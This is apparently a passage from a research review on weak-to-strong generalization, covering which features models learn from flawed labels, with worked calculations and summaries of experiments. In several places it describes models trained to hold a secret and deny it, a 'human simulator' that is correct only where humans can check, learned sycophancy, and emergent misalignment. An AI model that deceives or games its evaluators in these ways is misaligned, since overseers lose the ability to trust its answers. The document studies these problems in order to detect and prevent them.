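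Results on one of these sets may not carry over to another. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a weak negative correlation (−0.163) between models' scores on XSTest and their scores on newly generated borderline requests. It also found that models that refuse more of the harmful requests refuse more of the harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.836), as one would expect if refusals partly follow vocabulary or topic. A test therefore needs both harmful and harmless requests. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model safety-trained on fixed refusals refused 76.0% of the unsafe questions in XSTest and 9.2% of the safe ones. The 76.0% alone would also be compatible with a model that refuses anything that sounds alarming.

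### When no one can label the disagreement cases

All these tests need someone who knows the right answer, but a researcher can often find the disputed cases without such a person. She can train several probes on the same labels, with different methods or at different layers, and look for examples on which they disagree. An expert then needs to check only those examples. This fails if every probe has learned the same wrong feature, since they will all agree, or if no expert can answer the questions, as with tampering that no human could understand.

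Researchers study this last case through proxies, in which they know the answers but withhold them from the method they are testing. Mallen and colleagues treat easy questions as the ones humans can check, and score the result on hard ones. Other researchers use questions that experts can answer, give the method only labels from non-experts, and have the experts judge the outcome. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to hold a piece of knowledge and deny it. One model's replies are consistent with knowing that the user is female, but when asked directly, it says it doesn't know. Because the researchers put the secret there, they can tell whether a method has found it. In their tests, the most effective methods involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. However, a fact added by fine-tuning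 may be easier to find than one a model has picked up from its original training data.

Another proxy detects only whether the model is answering in an unusual way. Mallen and colleagues modelled the normal range of probe outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions. They then measured how far each new example fell outside that range, without using any examples of false answers. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Detection was near-perfect on most tasks and weaker on those where the model had barely learned Bob's errors. In practice, a developer would also have to choose a threshold, and a detector fitted only to easy questions may flag truthful answers to hard ones.

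These proxies assume that the model answers truthfully in the cases humans can check and switches to a different process in the others. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could instead use a single process throughout that does not track the truth but gives correct answers wherever humans can check them. The human simulator in the vault example works this way. An anomaly detector would find no change of process in such a model, and their experiments do not cover this case.

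## What models fine-tuned on weak labels have been seen to follow

Disagreement cases can show which feature a model learned from fine-tuning on weak labels, just as they can show which feature a probe reads. Researchers have run many of these fine-tuning experiments since late 2023, but most report only the trained model's accuracy. A few also record which of the labeller's mistakes the model repeats, or use labels whose mistakes follow a known rule. These experiments come closer to identifying the feature the model learned.

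### How much of the gap the student closes

In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues call the small model that supplies the labels the weak supervisor and the larger model that learns from them the strong student. They also trained a copy of the student on correct labels and called its accuracy the strong ceiling. Their main measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is

*PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)*

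where each term is an accuracy. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen correct labels has a PGR of 1.

One of the paper's smaller experiments used image classifiers. The supervisor, an old network named AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. A probe on the activations of a much better vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9%, its ceiling, when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%. A second vision model reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 57.8%. PGR is measured against each student's own ceiling, so a student with modest accuracy can have a high PGR.

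The main experiments used base models (not yet trained as assistants) from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered between almost none of the gap and more than 40%. They did worst in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, usually recovering about 10%.

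Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to judging harm, and its "correct" labels are people's preferences, so a student with a PGR of 1 would match the labellers' taste, including any bias they share. The language tasks also include four on moral judgement, such as whether an excuse for not doing something is valid. But for confidentiality, the plots number the datasets instead of naming them, so readers can't tell how results on these four compare with the rest.

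A positive PGR also doesn't show that the student follows the truth. In the earlier example of 1,600 statements, the annotator labeled 1,280 correctly. A student that learned her opinion perfectly, without her slips, would get 1,300 right. If a student trained on correct labels would make no mistakes, the PGR is 20/320, or about 6%, even though the first student repeats every one of the annotator's mistaken beliefs.

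### Whether the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. They measured it separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong. The table shows why this split matters, using two invented students on 100 yes/no questions. The supervisor answers 70 of them correctly, and the ceiling is 90%.

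| Student | Same answer where supervisor is right (70) | Same answer where supervisor is wrong (30) | Accuracy | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close imitator | 70 | 20 | 80% | 90% |
| Independent judge | 56 | 6 | 80% | 62% |

Both students have a PGR of 50%, but the imitator repeats two thirds of the supervisor's mistakes and the independent judge only a fifth.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the real students looked more like the imitator. Their agreement with the supervisor was consistently high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that repeated none of the supervisor's mistakes could agree with it only when it was right, so the excess agreement must come from shared mistakes.

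Larger students shared fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones. This surprised the researchers, because training rewarded students for matching the supervisor and larger students have more capacity to do so. They suggest that a pretrained model has trouble fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data. But students can also share a mistake without copying it, because some questions are hard for both models. Fewer questions are hard for a larger student, so it would share fewer mistakes with the supervisor even without training on the supervisor's labels. The trend probably reflects both less copying and more ability.

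### Stopping early

A student with unlimited data that fitted the weak labels exactly would reproduce the supervisor and have a PGR of 0. Real students see a limited number of examples a few times at most, so it matters what they learn first. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy on the true labels often rose at the start of training and began to fall well before the student had gone through the data once. The student was learning a pattern that predicts the supervisor's mistakes, since it could not have memorised examples it had not yet seen twice.

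To estimate how much overfitting to the weak labels lowered performance, Burns and colleagues checked each student against the true labels during training and took its best result. On the language tasks, the PGR was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when the student best matched held-out weak labels. In reward modelling, the gain was around 5 points. They call this "cheating" because a developer who had the true labels would not need weak ones. The method also overstates the gain slightly, since the best of several noisy measurements is partly luck. Still, the results are good evidence that these students learned the intended task sooner than the supervisor's errors.

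### The confidence loss

The researchers also changed the training objective so that a student could overrule its supervisor. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student's output towards the probability that the supervisor gives. The confidence loss pushes it towards a mixture,

*target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's own verdict*

where the student's own verdict is either 0 or 1 and *α* sets how much it counts. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.9 of being true, and the student leans towards false, so its verdict is 0. With *α* = 0, the target is 0.9. With *α* = 0.75, the highest value they used, it is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so training now strengthens the student's disagreement. They raise *α* from zero over the first fifth of training, which leaves the weak labels in charge at the start.

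With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. Students trained with it agreed with the supervisor less, mainly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, they matched the truth more often than they matched the supervisor's labels, as the independent judge does in the table, so they can't have been following those labels alone.

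However, the loss strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, true or not, much as the search methods without labels find whatever is most salient. The student's leaning was usually right on these standard tasks, but on a task where it leans towards a political slant or a common myth, the loss should strengthen that instead. The method also assumes that half of each batch is true. Burns and colleagues report poor results for related losses when the classes were highly unbalanced, as they would be in a collection of mostly harmless requests.

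In another experiment, on reward modelling, the researchers tried to make the task itself more salient. Before training the student on weak labels, they fine-tuned it to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without using anyone's preferences. This raised the PGR by roughly 10–20%, and together with stopping training at the best point it brought the PGR to about 30–40%. The result fits the idea that a learner picks up whatever is more salient. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text may also have taught the student something about what a good reply looks like.

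### Errors that the student can predict

If a student does better when it can't imitate its supervisor's errors, then the kind of error should matter as much as the number of errors. To test this, Burns and colleagues turned from fine-tuning to linear probes. They took a model's activations on science questions and trained each supervisor probe on only the first *k* entries of every activation vector. The student probe used all the entries, so it could copy the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. They compared three kinds of labels:

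| Labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| The supervisor probe's judgements | Little improvement on the supervisor, and agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Correct labels, with the same share flipped at random | Accuracy substantially higher than that of the labels |
| Judgements of a probe on the first 300 entries, with some flipped at random | Accuracy close to that of the 300-entry probe |

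The labels in the last row resemble those of the annotator with 1,600 statements, whose slips are random but whose mistaken beliefs follow a pattern. If the result carries over, a student trained on her labels would learn her mistaken beliefs but not her slips. The probe could represent the supervisor's judgements by construction, whereas a language model would have to represent the annotator's opinion on its own. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarises theoretical work that also suggests a student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

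Burns and colleagues then returned to the language tasks and made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. In one set the errors were random, in another they fell on the longest prompts, and in others they fell on the questions that a large model trained on correct labels was least sure of, or most confidently right about. The students' performance varied widely. With random errors, their accuracy often improved throughout training. With an actual supervisor's errors, they often improved for a while before they began to copy the errors. With errors on the longest prompts, they began copying much sooner.

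This result identifies the feature the student followed more precisely than the PGR can. The researchers chose which labels to flip by length alone, so a student that reproduces those errors must be using length or something correlated with it. The result also shows that students learn some features faster than others, even from equally accurate labels.

The most extreme test in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" added the supervisor's verdict to the prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Students trained this way had an average performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, the average was 0.046, compared with about 0.8. Because the added sentence is the only change to the task, the students were very probably reading the stated opinion instead of judging the question. Farquhar and colleagues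 found that methods without labels also followed an opinion stated in the prompt, though nothing rewarded those methods for it.

An annotator's mistaken beliefs fall between these cases because they don't appear in the prompt, but a model may be able to predict them. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than the students in their experiments imitated a small model's. If so, the finding that larger students copy fewer errors could reverse when the labeller is a person. To check this, the researchers suggest having schoolchildren supervise a strong model and seeing whether the results are similar.

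*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, as an example of an error that training encourages a student model to learn, because this simple rule predicts many human ratings and so greatly reduces training loss. The paper proposes describing the evaluator, including its errors, in the prompt during training, and replacing this with a description of an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. The hope is that the model ties the errors to the flawed evaluator and drops them when the description changes. For this to work, developers must know the errors well enough to describe them.

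### Students and supervisors with different mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares students trained on weak labels with the same models trained on correct ones, a comparison the agreement figures lacked. The students had 7 to 9 billion parameters and learned from the labels of supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using the confidence loss. The experiments covered 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from the earlier experiments, for a total of 180 training runs.

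The researchers mainly asked whether a student gains more when its mistakes differ from the supervisor's. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond chance. In the simplest version of their measure, for yes/no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to its answers.

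Students gained less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this comes from differences in accuracy, since a supervisor that is much more accurate than the student is less similar to it and can also improve it more. After correcting for the accuracy gap, a modest correlation of −0.35 remained. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

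They then divided the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the truth-trained copy of the student was right. Where only the truth-trained copy was right, the student trained on weak labels answered correctly 71.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so it gave the same wrong answer as the supervisor on the other 28.1%. Where only the supervisor was right, the student trained on weak labels answered correctly 42.2% of the time and gave the same wrong answer as the truth-trained copy on the other 57.8%.

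In these cases, the supervisor's verdict differs from the answer the model would give after training on correct labels. The students matched that answer more often than the supervisor's verdict, whichever was right. This is better evidence than a PGR that the weak labels mostly brought out something the student already had, although they also passed on a good share of the supervisor's errors. The students still did not quite follow the truth, because the copy trained on correct labels makes mistakes, and the students reproduced more than half of those where the supervisor was right.

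Goel and colleagues interpret the 42.2% as knowledge that the student gained from the supervisor. Some of it may be luck, since two training runs of the same model never make exactly the same mistakes, and random guessing would get half of these questions right. If their interpretation is correct, the truth-trained copy's accuracy is not an upper limit for the student. That copy averaged 86.3%, while a student that combined its knowledge with the supervisor's could have reached 89.2%. The students trained on weak labels reached 82.5% and their supervisors 79.2%.

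In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. If this continues, a strong student will have less to learn from another model's labels, and comparing the two will reveal fewer of their mistakes.

### Supervisors with a known bias

A supervisor can also be wrong because its own training data was unbalanced. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so the background predicts the animal in most photographs. A supervisor that has seen few of the exceptions may judge partly by the background, and a student trained on its labels then learns to do the same.

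Liu and colleagues varied the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. With enough labels, the student always improved on its supervisor when the two shares were equal. When they differed, the gain shrank as the mismatch grew, and in their mathematical model it could disappear however many labels the student received. Their experiments on image benchmarks support the analysis. A similar mismatch could arise with harm if a labeller learned from a collection in which nearly every request with an alarming word is dangerous, then labelled ordinary traffic in which hardly any such requests are.

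As a remedy, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about after the first round, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels better than the standard one. This consistently improved on ordinary fine-tuning across ten pairs of models when the mismatch was large. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss without selecting examples and found no improvement, so the selection may explain the gain. Like the confidence loss, this method relies on the student's own tendencies being better than the supervisor's.

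The exceptions in such a dataset are photographs where the animal and its background suggest different labels. Accuracy on those photographs alone would show which of the two a student follows. Liu and colleagues state their main results as the student's gain over its supervisor, which does not show this.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, also found that strong students learn a weak supervisor's wrong labels, in their case on maths problems. If the wrong labels are discarded, the remaining questions may be of lower quality, and the student then does worse on hard ones. Burns and colleagues had likewise found that training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were. Shi and colleagues' method improves both the labels and the questions, and some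 models trained with it reached a PGR of 100%, meaning they did as well as models trained on correct labels. This result does not show whether their remaining mistakes were learned from the supervisor.

### Labels from people

Most of these experiments use a model as the labeller, because researchers can make one quickly and know exactly where it goes wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compares human labels with a method that needs none. The method has a model label a dataset itself. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, subject to simple consistency rules, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

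One task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. The human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. Llama 3 70B did substantially better after training on its own labels than after training on the human ones. Errors in the single-annotator labels evidently harmed the student, but it is unclear from this result whether they were random slips or opinions that the student learned to imitate. A majority vote removes only errors that annotators don't share. If most people prefer the longer reply, the test labels will reflect that preference, and a student that has learned to pick the longer reply will score well.

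On another task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators scored 60% on the test questions, and their labels for 48 training examples were right only 53.8% of the time. The model reached 80% with either its own labels or correct ones, but scored lower with the human labels in its prompt. The model had an ability that the annotators lacked, and their labels did not fully bring it out. But labels this close to chance contain little consistent opinion to imitate, and they were given as examples in a prompt, without any fine-tuning.

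In the largest comparison, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on the model's own labels and another on high-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The two assistants were about equally good on average, but the one trained without human supervision scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus. They are harder to interpret because Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after correcting for accuracy. It is unclear which assistant this would have favoured here. An assistant could also score higher on safety either by learning to avoid harm or by learning to sound careful.

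Canavan and colleagues cite two findings that bear more directly on human error. In one, fine-tuning on faulty human labels left models worse than before. In the other, training on human ratings made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. The second finding comes closest to identifying which feature a model learned. People usually give the same rating to answers that are right and answers that seem right, and when a model's ratings improve but its accuracy does not, it has probably learned to seem right.

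Human labels contain information about what the labeller wants, which a model can't supply for itself. Wen and colleagues showed this with a deliberately arbitrary task, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance because nothing in the poems or the instructions pointed to that preference. A few labels from a person who had it, even with some mistakes, would have given the model a clue.

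## Forecasting which feature fine-tuning will follow

In most experiments with weak labels, researchers train a model and then test which feature it learned. A developer would rather know before training, while she can still correct some labels or add examples on which the candidate features disagree. The forecast should depend on how well each feature fits the labels and how salient it is. It should also depend on how far the model's weights have to move before its answers follow that feature, because training tends to end at a solution close to where it started.

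### Two candidates and a linear probe

A small calculation shows how these quantities interact. It describes a linear probe, or fine-tuning that adjusts only the last step of a model. Suppose the activation vector for a statement is

*h = m + a₁c₁u₁ + a₂c₂u₂*

Here *m* is the average activation, *u₁* and *u₂* are perpendicular unit vectors, and *c₁* and *c₂* are the two candidate features, each equal to +1 or −1. For truth, *c* is +1 on a true statement and −1 on a false one. The scale *a* is how far a feature moves the activations along its direction *u*, so it measures salience.

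The researcher subtracts *m* and trains a probe *w*. Its output is *f = b₁c₁ + b₂c₂*, where *b_k = a_k(w·u_k)* is the weight that candidate *k* has in the verdict. The label *y* is also +1 or −1, and the loss is half the average of *(y − f)²*. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes *w* in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It therefore changes *w·u_k* at a rate of *a_k* times the average of *c_k(y − f)*. Multiplying by *a_k* again gives the rate at which *b_k* changes:

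*db_k/dt = a_k² (ρ_k − Σ_j R_kj b_j)*

In this formula, *t* is training time, *ρ_k* is the correlation of candidate *k* with the labels, and *R_kj* is the correlation between candidates *k* and *j*. When +1 and −1 are equally common, a correlation is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. The bracket is the part of a candidate's correlation with the labels that the probe's output does not yet account for. Salience sets the speed of learning through *a_k²* but does not affect where the bracket reaches zero.

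In the example of 1,600 statements, the labels match the truth on 80% and the annotator's opinion on 98%, so *ρ* is 0.6 for truth and 0.96 for opinion. Truth and opinion match each other on 1,300 statements, which gives a correlation of 0.625. Suppose that truth has twice the scale of opinion, 2 against 1. Then truth learns four times as fast for the same bracket, and the equations are

*db_T/dt = 4(0.6 − b_T − 0.625 b_O)*

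*db_O/dt = 0.96 − 0.625 b_T − b_O*

Starting from zero, the weights develop as follows.

| Time *t* | Weight on truth | Weight on opinion | Verdict on the 300 disputed statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.18 | Truth |
| 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Truth |
| 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.39 | About to switch |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.47 | Opinion |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.80 | Opinion |
| End | 0 | 0.96 | Opinion |

The weight on truth peaks at *t* = 0.54, and opinion overtakes it at about *t* = 0.73. Truth ends with no weight because 0.6 is exactly 0.625 × 0.96. The labels agree with the truth only to the extent that the annotator does, so once the probe has learned her opinion, truth doesn't help it predict the labels any better.

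On a disputed statement the two candidate features have opposite signs, and the one with the larger weight determines the probe's classification. The probe classifies all 1,600 statements correctly until *t* = 0.73 and only 1,300 afterwards. At that point, its agreement with the annotator's labels jumps from 80% to 98%, so a researcher who watches that agreement will see an improvement and keep training. Something similar may have happened in the weak-to-strong students whose true accuracy rose and then fell within one pass through the data.

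### How much salience can do

In this example, truth leads at first only if its scale is more than 1.26 times that of opinion, since 1.26 squared is about 1.6, the ratio of 0.96 to 0.6. Raising the scale of truth to four times that of opinion delays the point where opinion overtakes truth only from *t* = 0.73 to about 0.80. Raising it further has no noticeable effect, because truth already reaches its full weight almost at once and opinion still grows at its own speed. Halving the scale of opinion instead delays the overtaking to about *t* = 3.2. The salience of the wrong feature is therefore more useful than the salience of the right one for predicting how long a developer can safely train.

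If the disputed statements are missing, the probe trains only on the 1,300 statements that the annotator gets right. Truth and opinion give the same label on these, so any two weights that add up to 0.96 fit equally well. Gradient descent divides the total in proportion to *a_k²*, which gives 0.77 for truth and 0.19 for opinion. The probe's predictions on disputed statements therefore match the truth, however long it trains.

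Of all the solutions that fit, this one changes *w* the least. Its *w* has length 0.43, compared with 0.48 for using truth alone and 0.96 for using opinion alone. Opinion needs a larger weight to produce the same output because it is less salient. So for a linear probe that starts from zero, the solution with the smallest change relies most on the most salient feature.

So the 300 consistent mistakes determine which feature the model ends up learning here, although truth is twice as salient. Removing statements that an annotator is likely to get wrong can help more than adding new ones that she gets right, provided the researcher can guess which ones she will get wrong.

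### What the calculation leaves out

A probe starts from zero, but a language model already tends to answer in some way before fine-tuning. If the model starts out truthful, with weights of 1 for truth and 0 for opinion, then under the same equations opinion overtakes truth at *t* = 1.09 instead of 0.73. The truthful start delays the overtaking but doesn't change the end point.

The calculation also assumes fixed activations, but fine-tuning changes them. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that training suppresses features a network doesn't use for its classification, sometimes even when they predict the label perfectly. The suppressed features often remain partly decodable. If fine-tuning weakens the truth feature as the model comes to rely on the opinion feature, retraining the model to follow truth with corrected labels would take longer than calculated.

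Real models have more than two features, which overlap and are never exactly +1 or −1. A model's best guess at the truth contains errors, which lower its correlation with the labels. Language models also usually train on a different loss and on a finite number of examples, some of which they may memorise. The calculation can still be a useful guide to direction, but its times and thresholds shouldn't be applied to a real model. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks trade fit against ease in roughly this way.

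### Extractability and evidence in language models

The closest test in language models comes from *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021). The paper addresses why models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, often relied on crude shortcuts after fine-tuning, even though probes could recover rich grammatical information from them. For example, one model treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the words were the same.

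They hypothesized that two things predict whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature. One is the feature's extractability, meaning how easily a classifier can learn to detect it after pretraining, and the other is the evidence in the training data against the competing feature. They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations. The description is short when a classifier can learn the feature from few examples.

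They first used artificial data. The input was a sequence of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. In one version the correct feature was whether the number 1 appeared, which is just as easy to detect. The network learned the correct rule when only 0.1% of the training examples contained the shortcut without the correct feature. In another version the correct feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, which was about a thousand times harder to extract by their measure. The network kept following the shortcut even when a large proportion of the training examples contained it without the correct feature.

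They then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of a correct feature and a shortcut. In one pair, the correct feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has the shortcut but is ungrammatical. They varied the share of training sentences with only the shortcut from 0 to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the model became almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the correct feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, but only −0.50 for GPT-2, which is the most like today's chat models. When the correct feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned it even from data in which the two always occurred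 together.

This supports the calculation on perfectly matched candidates, but weak labels reverse the roles of the features. In the grammar experiments, the correct feature always predicted the label, and the extra examples were evidence against the shortcut. In the annotator's data, her opinion predicts the label almost perfectly, so opinion corresponds to the correct grammatical rule and truth to the shortcut. Her 300 mistakes are evidence against truth and make up 19% of the data. That is close to 20%, one of the largest shares of such evidence that Lovering and colleagues used. Their results suggest that a model trained on her labels would not rely on truth unless her opinion were much harder to extract.

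Measuring extractability is also a practical obstacle. Lovering and colleagues did it by training a classifier on examples labelled by each feature, and they let this training adjust the whole model. The forecast is therefore partly a small fine-tuning run, and for truth it requires correct labels on some disagreement cases. Lovering and colleagues also note that they have not established a causal link, since they did not change how extractable a feature was and then fine-tune again.

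Pretraining can change which feature a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on data that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. One superficial rule was that "the" comes before "a". The models learned to prefer the grammatical rule only after abundant pretraining. This is weak evidence that truth may become easier to extract as models grow. But larger models probably also get better at representing people's opinions, and the grammar experiments didn't include a competing feature that improves in this way.

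*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends this line of work to reinforcement learning, which appears to have the same bias towards easy features. Developers use reinforcement learning to train chat models on human ratings, so the bias would also apply to harm labels given as ratings.

### When an easy feature beats a more accurate one

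In the linear calculation, the model always ends up following opinion because opinion fits the labels better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, show that other networks need not behave this way. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built data that let them vary the two separately, for example by making one feature larger than the other, which is much like changing the scale *a*.

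One feature predicted the label 90% of the time. Networks preferred the other feature when it was equally accurate but more available. When it was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less accurate. The researchers measured this preference by comparing each network with an ideal classifier that weighs both features correctly, so giving the less accurate feature appropriate weight did not count as bias. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear ones were relatively unbiased.

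They also analysed networks with a single hidden layer mathematically, under simplifying assumptions. A linear network shows no bias towards the more available feature. This is consistent with the calculation above, where scale affects training but not the final result. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, relies more on the feature with the larger product of scale and *μ*. The quantity *μ* measures how predictive a feature is, as the number of standard deviations between the feature's average and the dividing line between the classes.

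Their formula allows a rough comparison between truth and the annotator's opinion, in which the feature with the larger product of scale and *μ* dominates. Truth matches the labels 80% of the time, which gives a *μ* of 0.84, and opinion matches them 98% of the time, which gives a *μ* of 2.05. If truth has twice the scale of opinion, its product is 1.68, which is still too small. Truth would need about 2.4 times the scale of opinion. It could then keep its lead, whereas no amount of salience would allow this in a fully trained linear probe. The formula assumes that the two features are nearly free of noise and that the network is very wide. This comparison falls well outside those assumptions, so only the existence of a threshold deserves much trust.

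Their experiments with photographs provide the causal evidence that Lovering and colleagues lacked. They trained image classifiers to recognise types of bird in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. The classifiers relied on the background more than its predictive accuracy justified. When the researchers made the background less available, by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the scenery or dropping its colour, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background disagreed. The equivalent for harm labels would be to rewrite requests so that alarming words appear less often or less regularly. Editing a statement can't remove an annotator's opinion, because the opinion isn't in the text.

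A linear probe on a trained network can also have this bias. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned both an easy feature and a hard one. When both features predicted the new label well, the classifiers relied heavily on the easy one. Using linear probes may therefore not avoid the shortcuts that deep networks learn, because the bias is already present in the activations.

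### How small a change each solution needs

A feature's salience in the activations is a convenient proxy for the size of the change, but fine-tuning can alter every layer, and pretraining affects which changes are easy to make. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyze this effect in a diagonal linear network, a very simple model that multiplies each input by two weights in succession and sums the results. They assume that fine-tuning continues until the network fits its training data exactly. Of all the solutions that fit, fine-tuning reaches the one with the smallest total penalty. Each feature has its own penalty, which depends on how heavily the network used that feature in pretraining.

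For a network with a small overall starting scale of 0.01, balanced layers and new output weights of zero, their formula gives a penalty of 1.81 for putting a weight of 1 on a feature that pretraining never used. The penalty is 0.23, about an eighth as much, if the feature had a weight of 1 in pretraining. With other starting weights, pretraining makes no difference. In their experiments, the same starting conditions affected how well image classifiers generalized, and also small transformers trained on a simple arithmetic task.

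According to this theory, a forecaster should ask which candidate features helped the model during pretraining. Facts, common beliefs, alarming words and topics all help to predict text. The theory gives a reason why fine-tuning picks up features that a model already uses, but it gives no reason to expect it to pick up truth rather than common opinion. It also assumes that the model fits every weak label exactly, and developers usually stop training long before that.

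The size of the weight change may matter most when one solution is general and another is full of exceptions. In emergent misalignment, "give bad medical advice" and "behave badly" fit the harmful medical training data equally well, so fit can't explain why the model learns the broad version. It may do so because the broad version takes a smaller change. The model has already learned from its training text to imitate characters who are malicious in general, whereas characters who are malicious only about medicine are unusual. Training models towards each version and comparing how far their weights move could test this.

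The same reasoning applies to weak labels. If an annotator's mistakes have nothing in common, a model has to learn "the truth, except for lightning, bananas and so on" to match the labels, and each exception makes the change larger, which favours learning the truth instead. But if the mistakes are common misconceptions, the model may already have a single feature for what most people believe, and can reproduce all the mistakes by using that feature. A forecaster should therefore consider whether the mistakes share a pattern as well as how many there are.

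### What theories of weak-to-strong learning add

Two aspects of the simple calculation recur in several recent theories of which errors a stronger student copies from its weak supervisor.

One prediction is that a student copies the errors its own representations make easy to learn. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed activations. They split each model's activations into principal directions, which carry most of the reliable variation, and the rest. The student does worse than it would have with correct labels to the extent that the supervisor's errors lie along directions that are principal for the student but not for the supervisor. Other errors do not affect the student's answers on new inputs, even if the student memorised them in training.

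Researchers can compute this measure without any task labels by comparing the two models' activations. In experiments on eight datasets with 150 small transformers and 52 language models, it correlated strongly with student performance. It has been tested more thoroughly on actual weak-to-strong training than any other existing forecasting method. However, it predicts how well the student performs, not which feature it learns, and it can't be computed directly for a human annotator, who has no activations to compare. A researcher could substitute a small model trained to reproduce the annotator's answers, but the forecast would then depend on how closely that model's errors resemble the annotator's.

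The other recurring result is a turning point in training. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a simple linear network that supervises a larger nonlinear one, the student. With plenty of data, the student corrects the supervisor's labels early in training, but further training can then make it worse. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes early stopping as a cut-off between components in which the student copies the supervisor's answer and components that barely move from where they started. In the calculation, a feature with a small *a_k²* also barely moves if training is short. Stopping early protects a developer from the annotator's errors only if those errors are among the slow components.

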